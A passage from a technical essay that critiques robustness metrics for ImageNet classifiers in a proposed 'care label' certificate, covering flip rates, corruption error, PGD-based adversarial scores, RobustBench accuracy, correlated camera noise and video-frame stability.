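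ResNet-18's top-5 distance on the scale sequences averages 3.6 before this division. Moving the third guess to the top of the list gives a distance of 4, so the ranking changes almost that much between frames that a person would hardly tell apart.

### A flip can be a correction

None of these formulas uses the correct label, so the "toucan" classifier would have a perfect Pert score. Real models also gain from being consistently wrong. A model that calls a tabby a tiger cat in all 31 frames of a sequence gets the same score for that sequence as a model that labels every frame correctly.

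Some flips are therefore improvements. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted flips in both directions for Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They asked it multiple-choice questions, altered the pictures slightly, and asked again. Shifting the picture turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. Rotating it turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right. The shifts thus changed many answers but lowered accuracy only slightly.

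These questions had a few options, whereas an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes has far more ways to move from one wrong answer to another, so the proportions may well be different. Still, a buyer can't work out from a flip probability alone how many errors a perturbation adds. A flip does show that the model was close to changing its prediction, which is a reason for caution even where the new answer is right.

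Wani and colleagues also found that an average flip rate can understate how many pictures are affected. In their test, 6.2% of the shifted copies got a different answer from the original, but 16.8% of the pictures had at least one shifted copy that did. The average is more useful for a system that takes a single snapshot of each object, while the share of pictures with at least one changed answer matters more for a system that watches the same object for some time and reacts to any change.

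### Stability and corruption robustness rank models differently

The 2019 results show that perturbation robustness is not just a milder form of corruption robustness, so the label needs a separate column for each. All figures below are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Clean error | mCE | mFR | mT5D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 112.6 | 112.9 |
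| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 78.3 |

ResNet-18 handles corrupted images better than VGG-19, but VGG-19 is more stable on both ImageNet-P measures. The VGG networks do especially well when the image moves. VGG-11's flip rate on translation is 52%, compared with 63% for ResNet-18. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-18 does better, with a flip rate of 74% compared with 89% for VGG-11.

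Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that batch normalization, a layer that rescales the values passing through a network, made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. Their table supports the claim about perturbations only for the top-5 distance, which rose from 78.6% to 80.5% because the list of guesses became less steady. The mean flip rate fell slightly, from 66.9% to 65.1%, so the top guess, which the care label measures, did not become less steady.

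Wang and colleagues later found the same split between flip rate and top-5 distance, on a larger scale, in a newer version of ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was 80.1%, about four points above the 2019 version's. Its mean flip rate was much better, at 48.1%, but its mean top-5 distance was 95.4%, nearly as bad as AlexNet's. The newer version is therefore more stable when users see only its top guess, but not when they see five.

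Developers can improve both kinds of robustness at once. ResNeXt-101, a large relative of ResNet, improved on ResNet-50 in both, with an mCE of 62.2%, down from 76.7%, and an mFR of 43.2%. Multiscale networks, which process an image at several resolutions at once, lowered mCE to about 73.5% with no noticeable gain on ImageNet-P. Training matters as well as architecture. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared two copies of one ResNeXt-101 design. The copy trained only on ImageNet had an mFR of 46.1%, and the copy first trained on about a billion Instagram images had an mFR of 38.8%.

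### The Pert column

Morik and colleagues call their score the flip rate, but it is the flip probability, because they don't divide it by AlexNet's. If they did, AlexNet would score 1.00, as it does under Corr. Their printed formula also mistakenly tests whether two frames differ, instead of whether the model's predictions for them differ. As written, it would give every model a score close to 1, since the frames differ by design.

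The table sets their values beside averages worked out from the 2019 flip rates and AlexNet's flip probabilities.

| Model | Pert, 2021 | 2019 average, all ten perturbations | 2019 average, eight gradual ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.11 | 0.140 | 0.108 |
| VGG-11 | 0.06 | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

VGG-11 has the best Pert score of the four models and the worst Corr score. The three columns on the label measure different things, so a buyer who looked at only one could pick the model that does worst on another.

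The 2021 values fit the average over the eight gradual perturbations much better than the average over all ten. Morik and colleagues also describe later frames as more strongly perturbed, which is true of the gradual sequences but not of the noise. They probably left the noise sequences out, although VGG-11 scores lower on the label than expected from either average.

VGG-11 is very slightly more stable than ResNet-18 over the eight gradual perturbations, but less stable when the score also includes the noise sequences. A buyer whose cameras work in poor light would want to know this, since under Gaussian noise VGG-11's flip probability is about 21% and ResNet-18's is about 17.5%.

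A difference of 0.01 in this column means one more flip per hundred frame pairs. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 pairs, so AlexNet flips about 3.3 times per sequence, ResNet-18 2.4 times, MobileNetV3-Large 2.1 times and VGG-11 1.8 times. A difference of 0.01 therefore adds about one flip every three sequences. That could be a nuisance in a system that raises an alarm at every change, but it would hardly matter in one that takes a majority vote over many frames.

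Rounding makes the small gaps even harder to interpret. Scores printed as 0.07 and 0.08 could be 0.0749 and 0.0751, or almost 0.02 apart. VGG-11, MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet-18 are each 0.01 from the next. A third decimal place would show whether these models really differ on the test images, but the pairs within a sequence would still not be independent trials, because they all come from one photograph.

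### Measuring movement inside the network

The flip probability measures only how often the predicted class changes. A perturbation that shrinks a model's margin from 5 to 0.1 adds nothing to it, while a much smaller change that reverses a margin of 0.1 counts as a full flip. Some researchers therefore measure how far a perturbation moves the embedding, the model's internal representation of the image. The embedding is a long list of numbers from which a classifier's last layer typically computes the class scores.

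The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Wani and colleagues found that shifting a picture barely moved the embedding, with an average similarity of about 0.99. Writing a misleading answer across the picture lowered it to 0.866. In the smallest model they tested, the embedding moved close to the typical distance between unrelated pictures, but the answer often stayed the same.

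*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a single measure for a whole range of alterations. The measure was designed for foundation models, which are general-purpose networks whose embeddings other programs use for tasks such as classification. Let $P(x,k)$ be image $x$ altered at setting $k$, for instance compressed at JPEG quality $k$, and let $K$ be the set of allowed settings, including one that leaves the image unchanged. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of $x$, scaled to length 1.

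A measure based on cosine similarity takes the two altered copies whose embeddings are furthest apart:

$$R_{\cos} = \frac{1-\min_{k_1,k_2\in K}\cos\big(e(P(x,k_1)),\,e(P(x,k_2))\big)}{2}.$$

DivergenceRadius, the measure that Liu and colleagues prefer, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered copies:

$$R_{\text{DR}} = \min\big\{r : \text{there is a center } c \text{ with } \|e(P(x,k))-c\|_2 \le r \text{ for all } k\in K\big\}.$$

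For both measures, a lower value means a more robust model. Liu and colleagues require five properties of such a measure:

- It always lies between 0 and 1.
- It never falls when the range of settings grows.
- It is 0 if every altered copy has the same embedding as the original.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some group of copies are spread so evenly that they add up to zero.
- It stays the same if the whole embedding space is rotated.

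DivergenceRadius has all five properties, but the cosine measure lacks the fourth. Three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart around a unit circle add up to zero, so the measure should be 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the cosine measure gives $R_{\cos} = (1+0.5)/2 = 0.75$. DivergenceRadius gives the correct value because the smallest ball containing the three points has radius 1.

The general proof is short. If $n$ embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$ of length 1 lie within distance $r$ of a center $c$, then for each of them

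$$\|e_i-c\|^2 = 1 - 2\,e_i\cdot c + \|c\|^2 \le r^2.$$

Averaging over all $n$ embeddings removes the middle term, because they sum to zero. This leaves $1+\|c\|^2 \le r^2$, so the radius is at least 1. A ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every embedding, so the radius is exactly 1.

DivergenceRadius's advantage over the cosine measure is mostly theoretical. For two embeddings at an angle $\theta$, DivergenceRadius is $\sin(\theta/2)$ and the cosine measure is its square, so they carry the same information. The information can differ only when three or more embeddings spread in different directions. Liu and colleagues note that the extreme case did not arise with the ordinary edits they tested, and the two measures tracked losses of accuracy about equally well.

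Many perturbations have infinitely many settings, so Liu and colleagues test five evenly spaced ones. For JPEG quality between 30 and 70, these are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Welzl's algorithm, an established method, then finds the smallest ball. By the second property, testing only a sample of settings can make the radius too small but never too large. Five settings gave a value close to the one reached with more, but it may still be too low, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

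A certificate that used DivergenceRadius would have to solve two further problems. The first is that the same radius can mean different things for two models. A radius of 0.1 is harmless if a model keeps its classes far apart but serious if it packs them closely together. Wani and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how far an embedding moves with its distance from the embeddings of other, randomly chosen images.

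The other problem is that DivergenceRadius doesn't use correct labels either, so a network that gives every image the same embedding, much like the toucan classifier, gets a perfect score of zero. Liu and colleagues came close to producing such a network when they trained a model only to keep the embeddings of altered images close to those of the originals. Its average radius fell to 0.01 and its ImageNet accuracy to 0.16%, barely better than guessing. When they added a second training goal, to keep the embeddings of unaltered images near their old values, the radius was 0.06 and the accuracy 68%.

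## The noise score

The care label's Noise column measures resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to make the model err. Resistance to random noise, which is also called "noise robustness", counts toward the Corr score instead. Each Noise value is the largest adversarial change that leaves the model's accuracy almost the same, so higher is better, unlike in the Corr and Pert columns.

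### Projected gradient descent

The column is based on a test called projected gradient descent (PGD). The test uses the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise this loss, which training lowers by changing the weights.

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. At each step, PGD works out whether the loss would rise or fall if each number increased slightly, and then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has moved further than a limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon) from its original value, PGD sets it back to the limit. In symbols,

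$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^t + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $a$ is the size of a step and $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ stands for the setting back.

Scores based on PGD tend to overstate robustness. Any change it finds that makes the model err is a real failure, but when it finds none, a longer or better search might still find one.

Morik and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps with the CleverHans attack library. Their printed formula uses $\epsilon$ for both the step size and the limit on the total change. If the software did the same and started from the unaltered image, each pixel value could only stay the same or change by exactly $\epsilon$. This search is crude, but that probably mattered little here, because the loss is nearly linear over a very short distance and the first step already goes as far as the limit allows.

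### The search for epsilon

The stated aim was to find the largest $\epsilon$ at which the prediction stays the same for most images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set $\epsilon$ to 0.001.
2. Run PGD on the test images and measure the accuracy on the altered copies.
3. If accuracy has dropped by more than 0.0001, or one image in 10,000, halve $\epsilon$ and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, report $\epsilon$ as the score.

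The threshold is much stricter than the stated aim. The search allows a loss of only 0.01% of images, whereas "most images" could mean any share above half.

Morik and colleagues describe step 3 loosely, as halving $\epsilon$ when the accuracy itself falls below the threshold. They can't have done this, because a model whose accuracy was below 0.01% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ would have recovered long before $\epsilon$ reached the millionths. The table shows that the published scores fit the version above.

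| Model | Noise, 2021 (millionths) | Times 0.001 was halved | Share of one 8-bit brightness step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 15.62 | 6 | 1/251 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.49 | 11 | about 1/8,000 |
| AlexNet | 0.24 | 12 | about 1/16,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.12 | 13 | about 1/32,000 |

The last two columns are not in the care label paper, but they follow from its numbers. For example, $0.001/2^{13} = 0.000000122$, which is ResNet-18's score. The paper's unit, printed as $e^{-6}$, must mean $10^{-6}$. With the mathematical constant $e$, VGG11's score would be 0.039, far above the starting value. The "10 steps" in the paper must be steps of PGD, because three of the models needed more than ten halvings.

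Each step on the scale is therefore a factor of two. AlexNet passed at 0.24 millionths and failed at 0.49, so its real limit lies between them. ResNet-18's lies between 0.12 and 0.24. The two limits could be almost equal or nearly a factor of four apart, and the label shows a factor of two either way. Morik and colleagues compare their method to binary search, but a binary search would then test values between the last failure and the first success. A few more rounds would have given much finer scores with little extra computation.

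### Changes too small for an image file

An ordinary image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one brightness step is $1/255$, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search starts at about a quarter of a step, and ResNet-18's score is 1/32,000 of a step. Saving the attacked pictures as 8-bit files would therefore round away every change the attack had made. An attacker could use such changes only with access to the numbers inside the program after it had loaded the picture.

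This comparison assumes that $\epsilon$ applies to values between 0 and 1, which the care label paper does not specify. Pretrained PyTorch models take inputs divided by each color channel's standard deviation, which is less than 0.25. If Morik and colleagues applied $\epsilon$ after that division, the changes were more than four times smaller still.

The scores are also close to the precision of the arithmetic. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, and neighboring ones between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.06 millionths apart. ResNet-18's score is about two such gaps. The network rounds the result of every addition, and different processors add in different orders, so an image this close to a tie might get a different label on another machine even without an attack.

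Researchers seldom test such small values. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of face recognition networks, used unusually small limits, from 0.031 down to 0.00001, for some of its adversarial tests. Its smallest limit is still 20 times MobileNetV3-Large's score and 82 times ResNet-18's.

### A handful of images set the score

The strict threshold explains why the scores are so small. On all 50,000 validation images, a drop of 0.0001 is five images. The search continues as long as the attack can turn more than five right answers into wrong ones, so the sixth most fragile image determines where it stops, even if the remaining images are far more stable.

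Any ordinary network would probably score in the millionths. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), an ordinary ResNet-50 went from 76.13% accuracy to 0.00% under PGD with an $\epsilon$ of 4/255, or about 0.0157. If its accuracy fell steadily on the way, it would have lost the first 0.0001 at

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.7613}\times 0.0157 \approx 0.000002,$$

or two millionths. Accuracy probably falls faster at first, which would make the figure smaller still. A low Noise score is thus no sign that a model is unusually fragile.

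The score also depends on the number of images tested. Morik and colleagues used 3,000 images to measure runtime, memory and energy, but they do not state how many they used for the robustness tests. With 3,000 images, a single new error would lower accuracy by 0.00033, more than three times the threshold, so the most fragile image alone would determine the score.

In samples of up to about 10,000 images, the score tends to shrink as the sample grows, because each added image might be more fragile than all the others. Suppose that, for very small $\epsilon$, the attack can flip a share $g\epsilon$ of the images, where $g$ is a constant. The lowest limit among $n$ images then averages about $1/(gn)$, so doubling the sample halves it. Beyond about 10,000 images, the number of errors the threshold allows grows with the sample, and the score levels off. The most fragile of 3,000 images has an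 average limit of $1/(3{,}000\,g)$, while the sixth most fragile of 50,000 has an average limit of $6/(50{,}000\,g)$, which is 2.8 times smaller. The choice of sample alone could therefore change a score by one or two halvings, and MobileNetV3-Large, AlexNet and ResNet-18 are each only one halving apart.

VGG11 has a much larger lead, with a score 32 times MobileNetV3-Large's and 128 times ResNet-18's. That lead may be real, but it reflects only the few most fragile images, and the models may rank quite differently on typical ones. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models by how much two attacks had to alter images to make each model predict the class it had originally given the lowest probability. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18, but it comes third out of four in the Noise column.

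Clean accuracy also affects the score. Only images that the model classifies correctly can become new errors. On the full validation set, AlexNet classifies about 28,000 images correctly and MobileNetV3-Large about 37,000, so the more accurate model has more chances to fail. The "toucan" classifier can't lose any accuracy, so it would pass the first test and get 0.001, the highest score the procedure allows.

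### Accuracy at a fixed epsilon

Most researchers now instead fix $\epsilon$ in advance and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255, or four brightness steps, which is about 1,000 times VGG11's Noise score and 128,000 times ResNet-18's.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, made this the common standard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced the ranking in *RobustBench* (2021), counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and found it unclear which defenses worked and which had only faced weak attacks. They therefore test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are improved forms of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one, Square, uses only the model's outputs. An image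 counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. They also invite attacks designed for a particular model, in case developers learn to defeat AutoAttack without making their models more robust.

The face recognition study shows why testing with one attack isn't enough. One of its networks, trained with a privacy defense called MID, classified 95.0% of unaltered images correctly. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.031, it classified 88.8% correctly under Square, 16.9% under the smallest-change attack, 0.9% under each form of PGD, and none under all four together.

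On ImageNet, a longer PGD attack comes closer to AutoAttack but still gives higher accuracy. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list and confirm figures that the ARES project reported in 2025 for four strong models. All figures are percent accuracy on the same 1,000 validation images, with an $\epsilon$ of 4/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
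|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

PGD overstates the robustness of ResNet-101 by 4.3 points and of Swin-L by 1.6. With only 1,000 images, each figure also has a margin of error of about three points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 30 ImageNet models in RobustBench. The models' average accuracy was 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack. The best model, a version of Swin-L, scored 78.80% on clean images and 62.12% under attack, so an attacker could still make about a fifth of its correct answers wrong. The newest of the 30 models dates from 2024.

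All these models had adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. The four models on the care label had ordinary training. At 4/255 they would probably all score close to zero, as ResNet-50 did, and the column would not distinguish them. A smaller fixed limit, such as a quarter of a brightness step, would have suited them better, because thousands of images would then affect each score instead of a handful.

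Robust accuracy also applies only to small changes around the test images. To test models further from those images, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures designed to fool it, each model agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. These rates do not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the pictures were designed to be hard. But 17 other robust models, which played no part in making the pictures, also agreed with individual people less often (67.3%) than people agreed with each other (81.3%). Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more.

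### The whole curve

The Noise score and robust accuracy at 4/255 are two readings of one curve. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image $x$, with $d(x)=0$ if the model is wrong already. The robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of the $N$ test images whose smallest damaging change is larger than $\epsilon$:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : d(x) > \epsilon\}.$$

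The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero as $\epsilon$ increases. RobustBench reports the accuracy at $\epsilon = 4/255$. Morik and colleagues looked for the $\epsilon$ at which accuracy had fallen by 0.0001, which is almost at the start of the curve.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for measuring the whole curve, because the curves of two models can cross. They used attacks that estimate $d(x)$ directly, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every $\epsilon$. Since no single attack works best on every image, they ran several and kept the smallest damaging change that any of them found. A user can choose how much computing to use, and more computing can only tighten the estimate. The largest version of this mix of attacks traced the curve at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models that had not been used to design it.

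In their comparison of ten ImageNet models, changing $\epsilon$ moved every model by at least two places in the ranking. Only one pair of models had curves that crossed above 4/255, so most of this reordering presumably happens at smaller limits. A buyer who worries about changes of one brightness step should not rely on a ranking made at four steps.

To rank models without choosing an $\epsilon$, Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve. They divide it by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best of the tested models on every single image, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The area has a simple meaning, because

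$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x d(x).$$

The noise score is the average size of the smallest damaging change across all images, whereas the care label's score depends only on the most fragile ones. A few very stable images can raise the average, and the final score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Printing the robust accuracy at three or four values of $\epsilon$ on the certificate could avoid both problems.

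### Why random noise has to be larger

Random noise must be far larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a prediction. A simple case shows why. Take a classifier with two classes that computes $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ from $d$ input values and decides by the sign of the result. The shortest change that reverses the decision points straight at the boundary between the classes, and its length is

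$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input value. Most of this noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. Only the part that points toward the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is just $s$, however many input values there are. The noise reverses the decision with probability $\Phi(-r/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this to happen 1.5% of the time, $s$ must be about $r/2.17$. But the total length of the noise is about $s\sqrt{d}$, because all $d$ values contribute to it. For an image with 150,528 values,

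$$\frac{s\sqrt d}{r} \approx \frac{388}{2.17} \approx 179.$$

The noise is 179 times as long as the adversarial perturbation, and it still fails 98.5% of the time.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that this $\sqrt d$ scaling holds for many types of noise. For neural networks, whose boundaries are curved, they assumed that the boundary is almost flat near each image. They also assumed that the classifier uses many input values. If it used only one, random noise of a given maximum size would be about as dangerous as an attack of that size.

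They checked the theory on VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG11, with 200 ImageNet validation images. They fitted one constant on a simple handwritten-digit classifier and used it for VGG-19 without refitting. The predictions were close to the measured noise levels for every type of noise they tried. When the size of a change is measured by the largest change to any input value, as in the care label, their formula gives a ratio of about $0.41\sqrt d$, or 158 for a 224-pixel image. If an attacker can change an image's classification by changing each value by a tenth of a brightness step, the image would nearly always withstand random changes of up to about 16 steps.

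The same formula applies to coarse rounding of color values, which acts much like random noise. On 8,000 validation images, Franceschi and colleagues found that most could be stored with as few as 3 bits without changing VGG-19's classification, although the damage was visible. The formula worked less well for noise that fell only on the bright parts of a picture. White areas often belong to the background, so the noise was not independent of the features the network used. Spatially correlated noise can also violate this independence assumption.

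VGG11's Noise score is 128 times as high as ResNet-18's, yet its predictions flip more often under the faint Gaussian noise of ImageNet-P. In theory, an image further from the decision boundary should withstand both larger attacks and more random noise, so a model that does well on typical images in one test should do fairly well in the other. The result doesn't contradict this, because the Noise score depends on a handful of images and the flip probability on all of them. But a buyer with grainy photographs who relied on the column's name would pick the wrong model of the two.

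### Measuring random noise from outside

PGD needs the model's gradients, so outsiders can't run it on a model they can reach only through a web service. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a score that requires only adding random noise to the inputs, which outsiders can still do.

They add Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to every test input, compute the model's average error $E_\sigma$, and repeat this with fresh noise many times. The score is the smallest bound $\theta$ that the error stays within in at least 95% of the runs:

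$$\theta(\sigma) = \min\{\theta : \mathbb{P}(E_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 0.95\}.$$

A lower value means a more robust model. For classifiers, the error is a version of the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for input $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then

$$E = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(y_{ik}-p_{ik})^2.$$

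A perfect model gets 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Levene and Harris then divide the score by the error without noise and plot the result against $\sigma$. The curve usually rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off when the noise has obscured the signal. They suggest using the point where the steep rise begins as a practical limit for classifiers.

Levene and Harris tested small networks on five data sets, none of them ImageNet. The closest was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from which they used 1,000 test images. With noise on every pixel, the score reached twice the noise-free error at a $\sigma$ of about 0.15, where 1 is the normal spread of a pixel's values. With noise on a quarter of the pixels, it reached that level at about 0.46. For a network that predicted heart disease from clinical records, the score stayed below twice the noise-free error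 even at a $\sigma$ of 1, and they rank this network as more robust than the digit network.

Dividing by the noise-free error makes such comparisons misleading. The digit network's error was 0.0137 without noise, so an increase of 0.014 doubled it. The heart disease network's error was 0.1059 without noise, so it had not doubled by a $\sigma$ of 1, even though it had grown by about 0.10, seven times the digit network's increase. AlexNet's errors similarly distort relative mCE.

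The measure would have two more drawbacks on ImageNet. It uses predicted probabilities, so a poorly calibrated model would score badly even if noise never changed its answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided probabilities for this reason. The 95% bound would also add little, because with separate noise on each of 50,000 images, the random effects would nearly cancel out and every run would give almost the same average. The bound would describe only that average, whereas randomized smoothing, another method based on random noise, can bound the risk for a single image.

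## Correlated noise, correlated frames and background cues

A buyer who took "Corr" to mean correlation would expect tests that the care label doesn't include. Inputs can be correlated in at least three ways that matter in deployment: neighboring pixels can share noise, successive video frames resemble each other, and objects tend to appear in front of particular backgrounds. Certification could include tests for all three, though some would take more resources than others.

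### Noise that neighboring pixels share

The three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C change each pixel independently, but real photographs rarely have such noise. Most color sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera's software fills in the other two values from neighboring pixels. A simple method sets a missing green value to the average of the four measured green values around it. A quarter of any random error in one of those four values carries over to the average, and the green noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.5. Noise reduction, resizing and compression also combine neighboring pixels and spread the errors further.

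Correlated noise differs from independent noise in its spatial frequencies. Any pattern in an image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from one pixel to the next. Independent noise has the same average power at every frequency. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbors multiplies that power by

$$\left(\frac{1+2\cos\omega}{3}\right)^2,$$

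where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per pixel. The factor is 1 for the broadest waves ($\omega=0$) and 1/9 for the finest ($\omega=\pi$). Averaging also cuts the variance of the noise to a third, so bringing it back to its original strength triples the power everywhere. The resulting noise has three times the power of independent noise in the broadest waves and a third of it in the finest, although each single pixel is just as noisy as before.

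Broad noise is harder to remove. Suppose software shrinks an image by averaging blocks of $m$ pixels. If the noise has variance $s^2$ and every two pixels in a block have correlation $\rho$, the variance that remains is

$$\frac{s^2}{m}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

Averaging blocks of four pixels reduces independent noise to half its typical size, but reduces noise with a correlation of 0.5 between pixels only to 79%. The same is true of network layers that average over small regions. A model can therefore perform well on independent noise but worse on a real camera's noise of the same strength. The opposite can happen in a network that relies on fine texture, because correlated noise disturbs the finest details less.

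Rusak and colleagues, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained ResNet-50 against independent noise and against locally correlated noise. They used a second, small network, the noise generator, which turns random numbers into a noise pattern. The generator learns the noise that makes the classifier fail most, while the classifier learns to withstand it:

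$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the classifier and the generator, $p_\phi$ is the generator's distribution of noise patterns, and $\epsilon$ fixes the total size of the noise. PGD computes a separate change for each image, but this generator never receives the image, so it can only learn noise that is damaging across images in general. To produce independent noise, the generator processes each pixel separately. To produce correlated noise, one of its layers combines blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, so the noise at nearby pixels depends on some of the same random numbers.

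Half of each training batch was clean, 30% had noise from the current generator, and 20% had noise from earlier versions of the generator, so that the classifier would not forget that noise. Without the earlier versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C was about two points lower. The table gives the main results as percent accuracy.

| Noise in training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions | Snow | Fog |
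|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 33 | 46 |
| Gaussian, one fixed strength | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 35 | 44 |
| Learned, independent | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 36 | 44 |
| Learned, locally correlated | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 39 | 44 |

Correlated noise did slightly worse than learned independent noise overall but three points better on snow, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to the visual similarity between the learned noise and snow. The evidence that correlation itself helps is thin. They gave the correlated noise only about half the total size, 70 instead of 135, to make up for the generator's greater freedom, so the size may explain part of the difference. When they repeated the training with stylized images, which are photographs redrawn with the textures of paintings, accuracy on snow was 48% with both correlated noise and plain Gaussian noise.

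None of these results measures resistance to correlated noise directly, because ImageNet-C doesn't contain any. Certifiers could easily test for it by blurring independent noise, scaling it back to its original strength, adding it to the validation images and reporting accuracy for several widths of blur. Buyers could also measure their own camera's real noise, including its correlations, from the differences between repeated photographs of a still scene.

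### Neighboring video frames

ImageNet-P simulates movement by altering photographs. Shankar, Dave and colleagues used real video instead in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). For their test set, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, they took a random anchor frame from each of 1,314 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side. At a typical frame rate, the furthest of these is about a third of a second from the anchor.

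Even frames this close together can differ a lot when the camera or the object moves quickly. Four annotators therefore compared each neighboring frame with its anchor and rejected the neighbor if the motion, background or blur had changed significantly, or if only one of the two frames showed a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face. They looked at one pair at a time, since people easily miss changes in a longer series. The final set has 1,109 anchors and 21,070 approved pairs. Its 30 object labels cover 293 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so ordinary pretrained models can be tested on it without retraining.

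Shankar and colleagues report two accuracies. One uses only the anchors. The other counts a video as correct only if the model is right on every approved neighboring frame:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{10}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{b\in\mathcal{N}_{10}(i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(b)=y_i\big].$$

$\mathcal{N}_{10}(i)$ is the set of approved frames for video $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The tested models include three of the four on the care label.

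| Model | Anchor frames (%) | All neighboring frames (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4 | 32.0 | 17.4 |
| VGG11 | 57.3 | 41.3 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.9 | 41.5 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points. ResNet-18 is 4.6 points more accurate than VGG11 on single frames, but the two are nearly equal on whole sets of frames. That fits the Pert column, where VGG11 is more stable.

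Unlike flip probability, this metric uses the correct label and depends on the worst frame. The "toucan" classifier would therefore be right only on videos of toucans. If a model misclassifies only one frame in the middle of a 21-frame clip, its prediction flips twice in 20 comparisons, a flip probability of 10%, but the whole clip counts as an error.

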